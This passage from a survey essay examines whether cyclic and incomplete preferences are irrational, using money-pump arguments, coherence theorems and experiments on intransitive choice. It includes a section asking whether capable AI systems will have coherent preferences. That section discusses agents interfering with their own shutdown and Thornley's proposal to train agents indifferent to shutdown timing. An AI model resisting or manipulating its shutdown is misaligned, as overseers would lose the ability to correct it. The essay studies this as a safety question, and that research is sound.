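Thoma's three reasons don't show that every cycle contains a mistake. In each pair, the apartment hunter prefers the apartment that is better in more respects. If she has no figures for what the features are worth, it is hard to say which of her three preferences misrepresents her attitudes. To show that one of them does, Thoma would need to explain how partial attitudes combine, and her reasons don't explain this.

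### Ends that take time

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, also thinks that decision theorists start in the wrong place. He starts with the pursuit of ends over time, such as baking a cake or writing a book. In his theory, a rational person takes sufficient means to their ends and doesn't pursue incompatible ends.

Most goals leave some details unspecified. Suppose a baker making a cake stops to listen to the radio after whipping the eggs. There is no exact millisecond at which he has listened for too long, because he hasn't decided exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. At every moment he would prefer to listen a little longer. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality permits the baker to go back to the kitchen despite this preference, and requires him to do so on some occasions before it is too late, but doesn't specify when.

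If the baker never goes back, he has been irrational over the afternoon without being irrational at any moment. This contradicts Gustafsson's principle that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou shares Tenenbaum's general concerns about theories that ignore how long actions take.

The man with the device has the goal of living a life relatively free of pain. Tenenbaum thinks that, given this goal, the man may stop at any of many settings but must stop at one of them.

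Tenenbaum and Raffman test such solutions with the case of Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at some high setting of the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. It seems that he may take the money, even if someone who reached the same pain by turning the dial ought to have stopped there. Tenenbaum can explain the difference, because one injection doesn't threaten Barry's goal of avoiding pain, while a long series of steps would.

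Tenenbaum doesn't reject preferences altogether. He thinks that ends produce them in three ways:

- A single end can have better and worse results, so someone who wants a house and has no other relevant end should build it of brick rather than straw.
- One option can serve all of a person's ends better, as when one of two hikes is more beautiful, quieter and better exercise.
- A person can decide that one end comes before another, as a father does who leaves a football match to comfort his child.

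None of these gives the apartment hunter a preference. No apartment is better for all her ends, and she hasn't decided which end comes first. She also can't have the largest apartment, the best view and the shortest commute together, so she has to revise her ends. Tenenbaum's theory doesn't specify how. She might settle for a decent size, a pleasant view and a commute of under half an hour. If all three apartments qualify, she can take any of them and fully achieve her revised ends. She then doesn't need a preference ordering of the three, and she has no reason to form cyclic preferences either.

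This works well for people who are content with having enough. Chappell (2016, *Do we have Vague Projects?*) doubts that many people's ends are like that. He finds it strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency, and thinks that an interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree. Less pain is always better, so the man with the device still has to ask how much money each increase in pain is worth.

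### Does a settled trade-off amount to an ordering?

Defenders of standard decision theory think that this question has an answer at every setting, and that the answers rule out the cycle. Write u(n) for the overall value of setting n to the man, counting both money and pain. Then

u(1,000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1,000) − u(999)]

If he is worse off at 1,000 than at 0, the left side is negative. At least one bracket on the right must then be negative, so at least one step makes him worse off. He shouldn't prefer to take that step, and without that preference there is no cycle.

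In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson (2016) supposes that each payment is worth 5 units and that the total badness of the pain grows by about a third with every setting. The tenth step is worth taking because it adds about 4.3 units of pain, but the eleventh adds about 5.8, so the self-torturer should stop at 10. Budolfson compares this to pollution, which regulators try to allow only up to the point where more would do more harm than good.

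Elson uses the paradox of the heap to explain why every step still seems right. It seems that taking away one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet 10,000 grains can make a heap and five can't. Most philosophers conclude that this rule about single grains is false, although nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Similarly, the man's best setting may lie somewhere in a vague range, and any setting in that range is a reasonable place to stop. Elson, Andreou and Tenenbaum would thus give him much the same practical advice, but they disagree about whether it can be rational for him to always prefer the next setting.

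Elson admits that he hasn't dealt with steps that are truly imperceptible. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, there seems to be no reason to refuse $10,000 to avoid a change that can't be felt. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that the man keep a record of how he describes each setting. If he calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent, that is evidence that the next one hurts slightly more on average. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe the same setting on other occasions.

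Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If each cigarette gives the same pleasure, standard theory allows the smoker to smoke always or never, but not to have a few cigarettes and quit. They find this hard to accept. But the arithmetic supports the standard theory if the smoker values chances and pleasures in proportion to their size. A thousand cigarettes carry at most a thousand times the risk of one and give exactly a thousand times the pleasure, so a smoker who thinks a thousand aren't worth the risk should think the same about one.

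Barry's case is harder to judge. A defender of standard theory could say that Barry should accept the $100,000 because he hasn't earned a fortune from the device, so the money is worth more to him. Budolfson avoids this objection by placing the man at his best setting, with all the money he would have earned by then, and offering him one further step. The man knows the step will make him slightly worse off overall, but it may still seem reasonable to take $10,000 in return for pain he can't distinguish from what he already has.

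Budolfson considers a principle that would explain this. If one option is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any other, it is rational to prefer it. The principle could also explain why the candidate prefers A to B and B to C, if a difference of $500 is too small to matter compared with a higher rank. It doesn't apply to A and C, which differ significantly in both respects, so the candidate is free to prefer C. But small differences add up. Someone who ignores $500 twice has ignored $1,000, which the candidate thinks is worth more than two steps in rank.

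The candidate can't be forming these preferences by adding a fixed value for rank to a fixed value for salary. If they prefer A to B, the step from associate to full professor is worth more to them than the raise from $5,000 to $5,500. If they prefer B to C, the step from assistant to associate professor is worth more than the raise from $5,500 to $6,000. The two steps in rank together must then be worth more than the two raises, so the candidate should prefer A to C.

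The standard reply is therefore right about trade-offs that give each option its own value, since those values order the options. But a person can also settle a trade-off with a rule that only compares options in pairs. The apartment hunter could write down her rule and apply it to any two apartments for the rest of her life. Defenders of the standard view need a further argument that a rational person must value options singly rather than in pairs, because the fact that a person has goals doesn't show this.

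### Values that may not combine

Researchers who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values often represent those values as preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as basic, because a preference places one option above another without giving the reason. If we know only that the apartment hunter chose B over A, we can't tell whether she would like a fourth apartment, but we can make a reasonable guess if we also know that she chose B for the view.

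They propose to model human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate their options by separate standards, such as beauty or health. They then combine these evaluations, in a way that may depend on the context, and leave some options unranked when they can't combine them. Finally, they choose. In this model, the apartment hunter's cycle would arise at the second stage, when she turns three orderings into one set of preferences.

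Sometimes people may be unable to combine their values at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have a preferential gap between the two options.

That is a reason to doubt that preferences must be complete, but not that they must be acyclic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists reject completeness and ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", which roughly means that a person could fill in the gaps and end up with complete and coherent preferences. The would-be emigrant can do this by ranking the two countries either way. Someone with cyclic preferences can't, because adding preferences never removes the cycle. So this weaker standard still rules out cyclic preferences.

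### If goals come first

Suppose that whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's goals, and that preferences only summarise those goals. Gustafsson's premise that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free is then easier to defend, because the candidate's goals give a reason not to pay. A-minus gives the candidate the same rank as A but less money, so paying sets back one of the two goals without advancing the other.

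Another step that becomes harder to defend is in the Upfront Money Pump, where the candidate accepts C at the last offer because they prefer it to A. If that preference is a fallible summary, they should accept C only if the summary is correct. Suppose each step in rank really is worth more to them than $500. Then their preference for C over A is a mistake, and they can refuse C without losing anything they care about. They keep the full professorship without paying, but only by dropping the preference that made their preferences cyclic.

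For an agent like this, the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational doesn't depend on anyone offering trades. The professor on the remote island would make the same mistake about rank and salary as the candidate, because no fixed values could justify all three preferences.

The claim is harder to establish for agents whose goals don't give each option a value of its own. Such an agent still has reason to avoid any result that is worse than another for one goal and better for none, but it can do this without an ordering. Avoiding these results also isn't enough to keep the man with the device from setting 1,000, which is worse than setting 0 for his comfort but much better for his bank balance. To rule it out, he needs something more, such as Andreou's categories, a goal of living without much pain, or a definite amount of money he would accept for a given amount of pain.

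Budolfson suggests that coherence can be important without being required of everyone. Perfectly coherent preferences would serve people's ends best if they had unlimited time and attention. Because real people's time and attention are limited, they may sometimes serve their ends better with preferences that are not fully coherent. An apartment hunter with one afternoon to decide can reasonably compare apartments by counting goals, and work out what a view is worth to her only if she notices that she is paying to end up back where she started.

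## Do the arguments predict that capable AI systems will have coherent preferences?

An apartment hunter may put up with a preference cycle because fixing it isn't worth the time. Many writers on AI risk expect advanced systems to be less tolerant of such cycles. They rely on a coherence argument, whose first premise is that agents pursue dominated strategies unless they behave like expected utility maximisers. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers add that capable agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that such agents will behave like expected utility maximisers.

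The claim that capable AI systems will have coherent preferences is a forecast, so proving that cyclic preferences are irrational wouldn't establish it. Training might also give a system coherent preferences for reasons that have nothing to do with rationality.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro put forward the argument in 2007 and developed it in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argued that systems able to improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it. In a talk on the subject, published as *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he claimed that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.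 He gave circular preferences as the simplest case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more cautious version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He argued that strong and general optimisation should remove any violation of coherence that is simple enough for people to predict. We then couldn't predict where such an agent's preferences are incoherent, even if some of them are. Similarly, a beginner can't predict which mistakes a chess grandmaster will make, although grandmasters make some.

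Yudkowsky estimated a 75 percent chance that an agent powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have gone through this kind of optimisation. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that gets its power by running a fixed set of algorithms on a huge scale and never improves them. His version of the argument seems to cover a cycle over three contracts, which anyone can spot from three choices. It is less clear whether it covers a cycle that appears only in comparisons nobody has thought to make.

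### What the theorems prove

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the argument's first step. The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity together imply expected utility theory. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short explanation of such results, notes that it is remarkable that a single number for each outcome captures preferences among infinitely many prospects.

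The theorem implies that an agent who violates any of the axioms can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser, but it isn't about trades or losses, and such an agent may lose nothing. The philosopher Adam Bales notes that nobody has found a way to impose a sure loss on someone who violates continuity, such as a person who would accept no risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. The nearest thing to a sure loss is that this person would pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten chance of death and would also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be odd, but each penny buys them a lower risk of death.

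Roughly, the complete class theorem shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that assigns every possible circumstance a probability above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with a preference cycle will lose anything.

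Rohin Shah thinks that leaving out this assumption is a harmless mistake. Thornley disagrees, because completeness and transitivity are much of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish. Thornley is clearly right about cycles. The AI researcher John Wentworth, who rejects some of Thornley's other conclusions, also accepts that the classic theorems start from properties that powerful agents don't obviously have. He thinks a better theorem would need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent. He also knows of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, and real systems could probably be no more than that.

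*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, still uses the argument. It presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classic coherence theorem, then appeals to selection to explain why real agents might satisfy the theorem's axioms. It argues that money pumps leave agents with intransitive preferences poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that are well modelled as maximising something. This separates the theorem from the forecast, as Thornley recommends. But the reasoning supports only the forecast that cycles will disappear, and only for agents that lack foresight or meet an exploiter who uses a better series of offers. It gives no reason to expect complete preferences.

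### The egg and the album

Thornley's own example concerns completeness. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg, and a dealer has found her long-lost wedding album. She has a preferential gap between the two, and adding a dollar to either one or taking a dollar away wouldn't make her prefer one to the other. The dealer will offer her the album for the egg. If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg for the album plus a dollar.

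A is the egg, B is the album, and A-minus is the egg with a dollar less. She has no preference between A and B, so she may trade A for B. She also has no preference between B and A-minus, so she may then trade B for A-minus. She ends up with A-minus, although she could have kept A.

Her preferences permit this loss but don't force it on her, whereas the dean's candidate has to pay in the Upfront Money Pump. She can avoid the loss by following a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg, she refuses A-minus and keeps the album, which she doesn't mind because she has no preference between those two.

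Thornley shows that the rule never makes such an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It turned down X only because at least one of them is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned down X.

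The proof fails for an agent with a preference cycle, because its strict preferences aren't transitive. Suppose the dean's candidate follows the rule in the Upfront Money Pump, refuses A-minus and B, and is then offered C for A. The rule forbids C, because the candidate has turned down B and prefers B to C. So the candidate has to keep A, despite preferring C. The rule saves them $20 but makes them act against a preference, which is the difficulty Gustafsson finds in resolute choice. In the dean's original scheme, a candidate who has swapped A for C and C for B can choose only between B and A-minus, and the rule forbids both because they are worse than A, which the candidate gave up.

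Thornley accepts this difference, since an agent with gaps needs an earlier plan only to break ties. Thornley also suspects that the money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all fail if the one for completeness does, because Gustafsson's versions assume completeness. The Upfront Money Pump uses only strict preferences and doesn't assume completeness, so it works as well on a candidate who also has gaps between other options. This criticism of coherence arguments therefore doesn't undermine the case against cycles.

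A candidate with a cycle could still follow the rule and keep the money. One participant in the online debate suggested that such an agent would look like one with orderly preferences, since any single series of its choices could come from an agent that ranks outcomes. Thornley replied that several series would reveal the difference. A candidate who sticks to a plan may keep B when offered A-minus at the end of the dean's original scheme, but would choose A-minus over B if those were the only two options they had ever had, and no ranking fits both choices. Predicting the agent's behaviour would therefore require knowing its history as well as its options.

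### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

Wentworth once thought incomplete preferences were harmless. The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and David Lorell then argued that agents with such preferences will tend to complete them. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and switch toppings only if both agree. The numbers are the utilities of three of the toppings.

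| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

Suppose they expect to have a mushroom pizza and an offer of anchovy on 40 evenings, and an anchovy pizza and an offer of pepperoni on 20 other evenings. They could agree that John will give way a quarter of the time and David half the time. On average, they then switch from mushroom to anchovy on ten evenings and from anchovy to pepperoni on ten. They eat anchovy as often as they would without the agreement, but have ten more pepperoni pizzas and ten fewer mushroom ones. Each gains 10 units of utility.

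A single agent with the same pattern of preferences could make such a bargain with itself by committing in advance to accept some trades. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. The owner of the egg, for example, prefers the egg with an extra dollar to the egg alone but can't compare either with the album. They think that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable because the agent can gain by completing them, and that a utility function can represent any preferences that aren't strongly incomplete.

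Thornley replies that the gain depends on how the agent handles its gaps. John and David decide whether to veto each trade without considering what it might lead to. If they knew that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, both could accept the first trade for the sake of the second, without completing their preferences. If they didn't know, they would miss out on the pepperoni without realizing it, so they would have no reason to change.

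The argument may therefore work best when someone with foresight designs an agent without it. Wentworth and Lorell mention human designers, evolution and training as possibilities. But Thornley shows that even a designer with foresight doesn't always gain by closing a gap. Suppose an agent without foresight chooses A over B with probability p. There is an even chance that choosing B would later have led to an improved version of A, and an even chance that choosing A would later have led to an improved version of B. The agent misses an improvement with probability

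0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so making it always choose A, or always B, doesn't help. If the chances were 60 and 40 percent, making it always choose B would reduce the probability of a miss to 40 percent. To do better than that, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and then the gap would do no harm.

Wentworth answered that real agents often think ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded by treating a choice that may lead to further offers as a gamble and letting the agent compare gambles. This led to a dispute about how an agent with gaps should compare them. One participant proposed, in effect, that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it might turn out better and can't turn out worse, with a gap counting as "not worse". That principle would remove many gaps, and Thornley showed that it also creates a cycle.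 Suppose a coin toss decides which prize the owner of the egg gets.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Album | Album |
| 2 | Album minus a dollar | Egg plus a dollar |
| 3 | Egg | Egg |
| 4 | Egg minus a dollar | Album plus a dollar |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 on heads, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 on tails, gamble 3 beats gamble 4 on heads, and gamble 4 beats gamble 1 on tails. In each comparison, there is a gap on the other side of the coin. The principle therefore gives her a preference cycle over gambles, although she has none over prizes. If cycles are worse than gaps, this is a poor way to get rid of gaps.

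Tomi Francis and Gustafsson defend a different principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). They think an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of better outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the dealer adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the woman has a gap between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives her an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, and the right box gives her the same chances without the dollar, so their principle requires her to prefer the left box. The principle restricts her preferences between gambles, but she still has a gap between the egg and the album.

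### A rule that keeps the gaps

Sami Petersen turned Thornley's rule into a formal theory in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). At each choice, an agent that follows Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, considers the plans that are acceptable given its preferences and may pick any of them that is not worse than a plan available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. The result holds under uncertainty, and it holds whether the agent uses backward induction or sticks to a plan.

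The theorem allows intransitive preferences but not cyclic ones. It assumes strong acyclicity, which forbids any circle in which the agent ranks each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste fails this test, because two indifferences and one strict preference form such a circle. Strong acyclicity allows any number of gaps in the agent's preferences. It holds exactly when those gaps could be filled to give a complete and transitive ranking. So the strongest formal defence of disorderly preferences against the coherence argument assumes that they contain no cycles.

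An agent that follows the rule restricts its later choices each time it turns down an option, so Petersen also asks whether it will gradually come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has limits, even for an agent that keeps discovering options it hadn't thought of. If the options fall into groups so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same group, the agent always remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

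This guarantee doesn't cover most ordinary gaps. The owner of the egg may be unable to compare it with the album, but she would surely prefer the album to the egg minus a million dollars. The egg and the egg minus a million dollars belong in the same group, but she can compare the album with only one of them. So her options don't form the kind of groups that Petersen's result requires.

Wentworth accepted Petersen's mathematics but thought the problem came back once the agent had picked a plan. The agent then behaves as though it preferred that plan's outcome, and he thought this behaviour is what matters to the people around it. Petersen compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. When the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, and next time it may go to the water. Both ended up asking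 whether, over many choices, the agent will ever give up something to get one option rather than the other.

That question matters for safety because some researchers want AI systems to have preferential gaps. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down early and late, so that they won't spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will often care about the timing. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions an assumption behind the theorems that suggest it is hard to keep agents from interfering with shutdown. An agent might be indifferent between a history in which it interferes with a shutdown button and one in which it doesn't, but not if both histories begin with a person asking it to leave the button alone. An agent that cares about people's wishes could then have a reason to allow a shutdown,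 whether or not its preferences are complete.

Developers may therefore have a reason to produce agents with gaps in their preferences. It is much harder to see why they would want agents with cyclic preferences.

### Three kinds of pressure

Even if the coherence argument fails as a proof, it can still identify pressures that move AI systems towards coherent preferences. Grace suggests that an incoherent system might correct itself, be corrected by the people or processes that create it, or lose out to more coherent competitors. She thinks all three make coherence more likely but don't guarantee it.

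AI Impacts lists four necessary conditions for self-correction. Grace says less about the other two routes, but their requirements for removing a preference cycle are fairly easy to infer.

| Route | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Self-correction | The system can detect the cycle, expects it to cost enough to be a priority, treats the cost as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences |
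| Design and selection | The developers or their training process come across the cycle, care about its cost, and can remove it without spoiling something they value more |
| Competition | The system has rivals without the cycle, the cycle costs it resources it needs to survive, and other differences between the rivals don't outweigh that cost |

Grace gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can use the gym less than before. As Shah's argument shows, an observer could always interpret the program as liking exactly this sequence. Grace replies that the program's internal workings are what matter. If it wants the user to have both gym access and money but weighs them differently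 in different comparisons, it is wasting something it cares about and so has a reason to change.

Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither person will let the other drive off. The cars look the same for now, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and leave. If she is right, forecasters need to know how a system produces its choices, because they may not be able to tell from the choices alone whether it is under any pressure to change.

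A system that can alter its own preferences may still have reasons to keep cyclic ones. Bales points out that if an AI system that prefers C to A built a successor that preferred A to C, the successor might pay to exchange C for A. The first system would see this as paying for something worse, and would accept it only if it expected to lose more by keeping the cycle, as the dean's candidate might before the upfront series of offers.

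Thornley admits, however, that an agent with a gap between two options loses nothing, by its present preferences, if it later comes to prefer one of them. This is a problem for the shutdown proposal, because the agent has no obvious reason to preserve the gap that makes it safe. A system may therefore defend each preference in a cycle but let its gaps close. One would expect roughly the opposite from the money pumps, which are much more effective against cycles than against gaps.

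Outside pressure on a system to be coherent depends on what its developers want. AI Impacts notes that creators mainly have a reason to make a system's preferences match their own, which makes the system more coherent only if they are more coherent than it is. If the apartment hunter who compares features by counting trained an assistant to choose exactly as she does, she would be training it to have the same cyclic preferences.

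### Is avoiding exploitation worth the cost?

Bales asks whether it would be worthwhile for developers, or the systems themselves, to remove every exploitable preference from artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems roughly comparable to people across a wide range of intellectual work. He thinks the benefits of doing so are smaller than they look.

A system will lose something because of a cycle in its preferences only if someone knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it, and has the right things to trade. For example, a trader who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit a cycle that involves it. A determined exploiter can also use other methods, such as the false information that fraudsters rely on or the threats that powerful states rely on. These methods work even on agents with coherent preferences, so a system that got rid of its cycle would still have to guard against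 them.

Bales also describes the drawbacks of making preferences coherent. The effort could instead go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. Exact expected utility calculations also become impossible for any computer once a system distinguishes enough possible states of the world. A system can make them manageable by describing the world more coarsely, but then it may miss things that matter.

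He finds a hint in existing institutions. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Either the cycles do the companies little harm, or majority voting has advantages that make up for it. This is suggestive, but boards also have chairs, agendas and members who remember past decisions, and any of these may stop a rival from exploiting a cycle.

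Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He thinks the arguments may still support a weaker prediction, that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. He adds, for the same reason as Shah, that even this prediction tells us little until we know something about what the systems want.

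His doubts about the effort required apply less strongly to acyclicity than to the full theory. Working out the exact expected utility of an action may be impossible, but a system can avoid cycles among its options by giving each one a rough score and picking the highest, however bad the scores are. It doesn't have to search for cycles. Avoiding them takes more effort for a system that compares options directly in pairs, because someone would have to find its cycles or replace its method.

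### What training rewards

Whether AI systems end up with a score for each option depends largely on how developers train them. Levine notes that in reinforcement learning, a numerical reward expresses an objective explicitly. Suppose a developer rewards an AI recruiter with 3 points for contract A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and trains it on choices between every pair. Whenever the recruiter picks C over A, it earns 1 point instead of 3, so training will push it away from that choice. This would remove a cycle even if nobody offered the recruiter a series of trades.

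The form of the rewards may therefore be a better reason than money pumps to expect capable systems to have acyclic preferences. The same is true when developers combine human judgments into a single score. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, the score will reverse at least one of them, and a system that learns to maximise the score will learn an ordering that the majority doesn't have.

But this reasoning concerns the reward, and Levine warns that agents often don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially when they work in conditions that differ from their training. Levine also warns that no theory yet predicts an agent's goals from its training. If the recruiter's training had included only choices between A and B and between B and C, it might have learned to prefer A to B and B to C, but nothing would have corrected a preference for C over A. It might first face a choice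 between A and C after its release.

Developers can reward a system for how it acts as well as for the outcome. One contributor to a May 2026 discussion of these arguments gives the example of a trading program that copies a successful trader but does nothing whenever the trader would break the law. Another example is a chess program that considers only legal moves and still plays far better than any person. The trading program sometimes passes up profit. This would be a loss if profit were its only goal, but its developers also trained it to stay within the law.

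## How do people, animals and AI models with inconsistent preferences fare?

A system faces pressure to lose its preference cycles only if it has some and they leave it worse off. Researchers have looked for circular choices in students, fish, worms and language models, and economists have calculated how much a trader could gain from shoppers whose purchases are inconsistent.

### Students who choose in a circle

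In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) describes an employer who hires the applicant with the higher IQ score, unless two applicants' scores are very close, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. Small differences in IQ that the employer ignores can add up to one that matters, so the choices can form a cycle. Tversky designed five gambles to tempt people into following a similar rule.

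| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the difference between a and e and choose the one with the better chance.

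He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates for this pattern and kept the eight who showed it. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

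Tversky counted someone as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students violated transitivity, and his statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation for five of them. One student explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the probability of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

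Someone with this pattern could swap e for d, d for c, c for b and b for a, getting a larger prize each time. The swaps would lower their average winnings by 37 cents, and they would then want e back. Nobody offered the students these trades, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have accepted them all. The pattern depended on the exact gambles. In another group of 36 students, 13 showed it with these five gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

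### A cycle or a change of mind?

Choices can form a cycle even if the person has an orderly ranking every time they choose. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who meets her student three times a week in the alumni centre, the library or the coffee shop. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. Over the term she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. This counts as a cycle by Tversky's standard, although each day she ranks the places by distance.

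Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Write P(x, y) for how often a person chooses x over y. If the person has some complete and transitive ranking each time, though perhaps a different one on different days, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The professor only just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Under Tversky's standard, the colleague would pass and the professor would fail.

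When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six fell outside the limits, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. Similarly, they found significant violations in only four of 107 other data sets that pooled people's choices. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation, both from the same student.

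These results show that changing rankings could explain most of the data, not that people had such rankings. Someone with a fixed cycle who chose wrongly a third of the time would produce exactly the professor's proportions and pass the test.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to try to tell whether cyclic choices come from mistakes or from cyclic preferences. People answer easy questions faster and make fewer mistakes on them. If cycles came from mistakes, most of them should include at least one slow choice. In one experiment, the average participant's majority choices violated transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and 54 percent of these violations involved only fast choices. In another, the average was 47 of 306, and 90 percent of the violations involved only fast choices.

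This simple count would still classify the professor, who picks the closest place quickly every day, as having cyclic preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues designed their full method to exclude changing rankings as well as mistakes, and they still found a substantial number of cycles. In one common pattern, the reverse of the one Tversky looked for, people accept a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better chances of winning it, then give up all of that improvement for one large increase in the prize.

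So some people probably have cyclic preferences between gambles. But about four fifths of the possible cycles in one experiment, and 85 percent in the other, didn't appear in people's majority choices. An observer who assumed that people rank the gambles would predict most of the choices correctly and go wrong mainly where small differences add up.

### What could a trader take from a shopper?

In 2011 the economists Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could have gained from a shopper's recorded purchases. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) shows how such a gain arises, using an example with two purchases and two goods, here called bread and cheese.

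| Week | Loaf of bread | Piece of cheese | What the shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 loaf, 2 cheeses | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 loaves, 1 cheese | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper could have bought the other basket and had a dollar left. The purchases therefore suggest that the shopper prefers each basket to the other, which is a cycle of two.

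Suppose a trader starts with one loaf and two cheeses. In week 1 the trader sells them to the shopper for $5 and buys two loaves and one cheese for $4. In week 2 the trader sells those for $5 and buys one loaf and two cheeses for $4. The trader now has the original stock plus $2, which is 20 percent of the $10 the shopper spent. A longer record may contain many such cycles, and the index averages the gain over them. Echenique, Lee and Shum applied it to households' food purchases and found many violations, most of them small.

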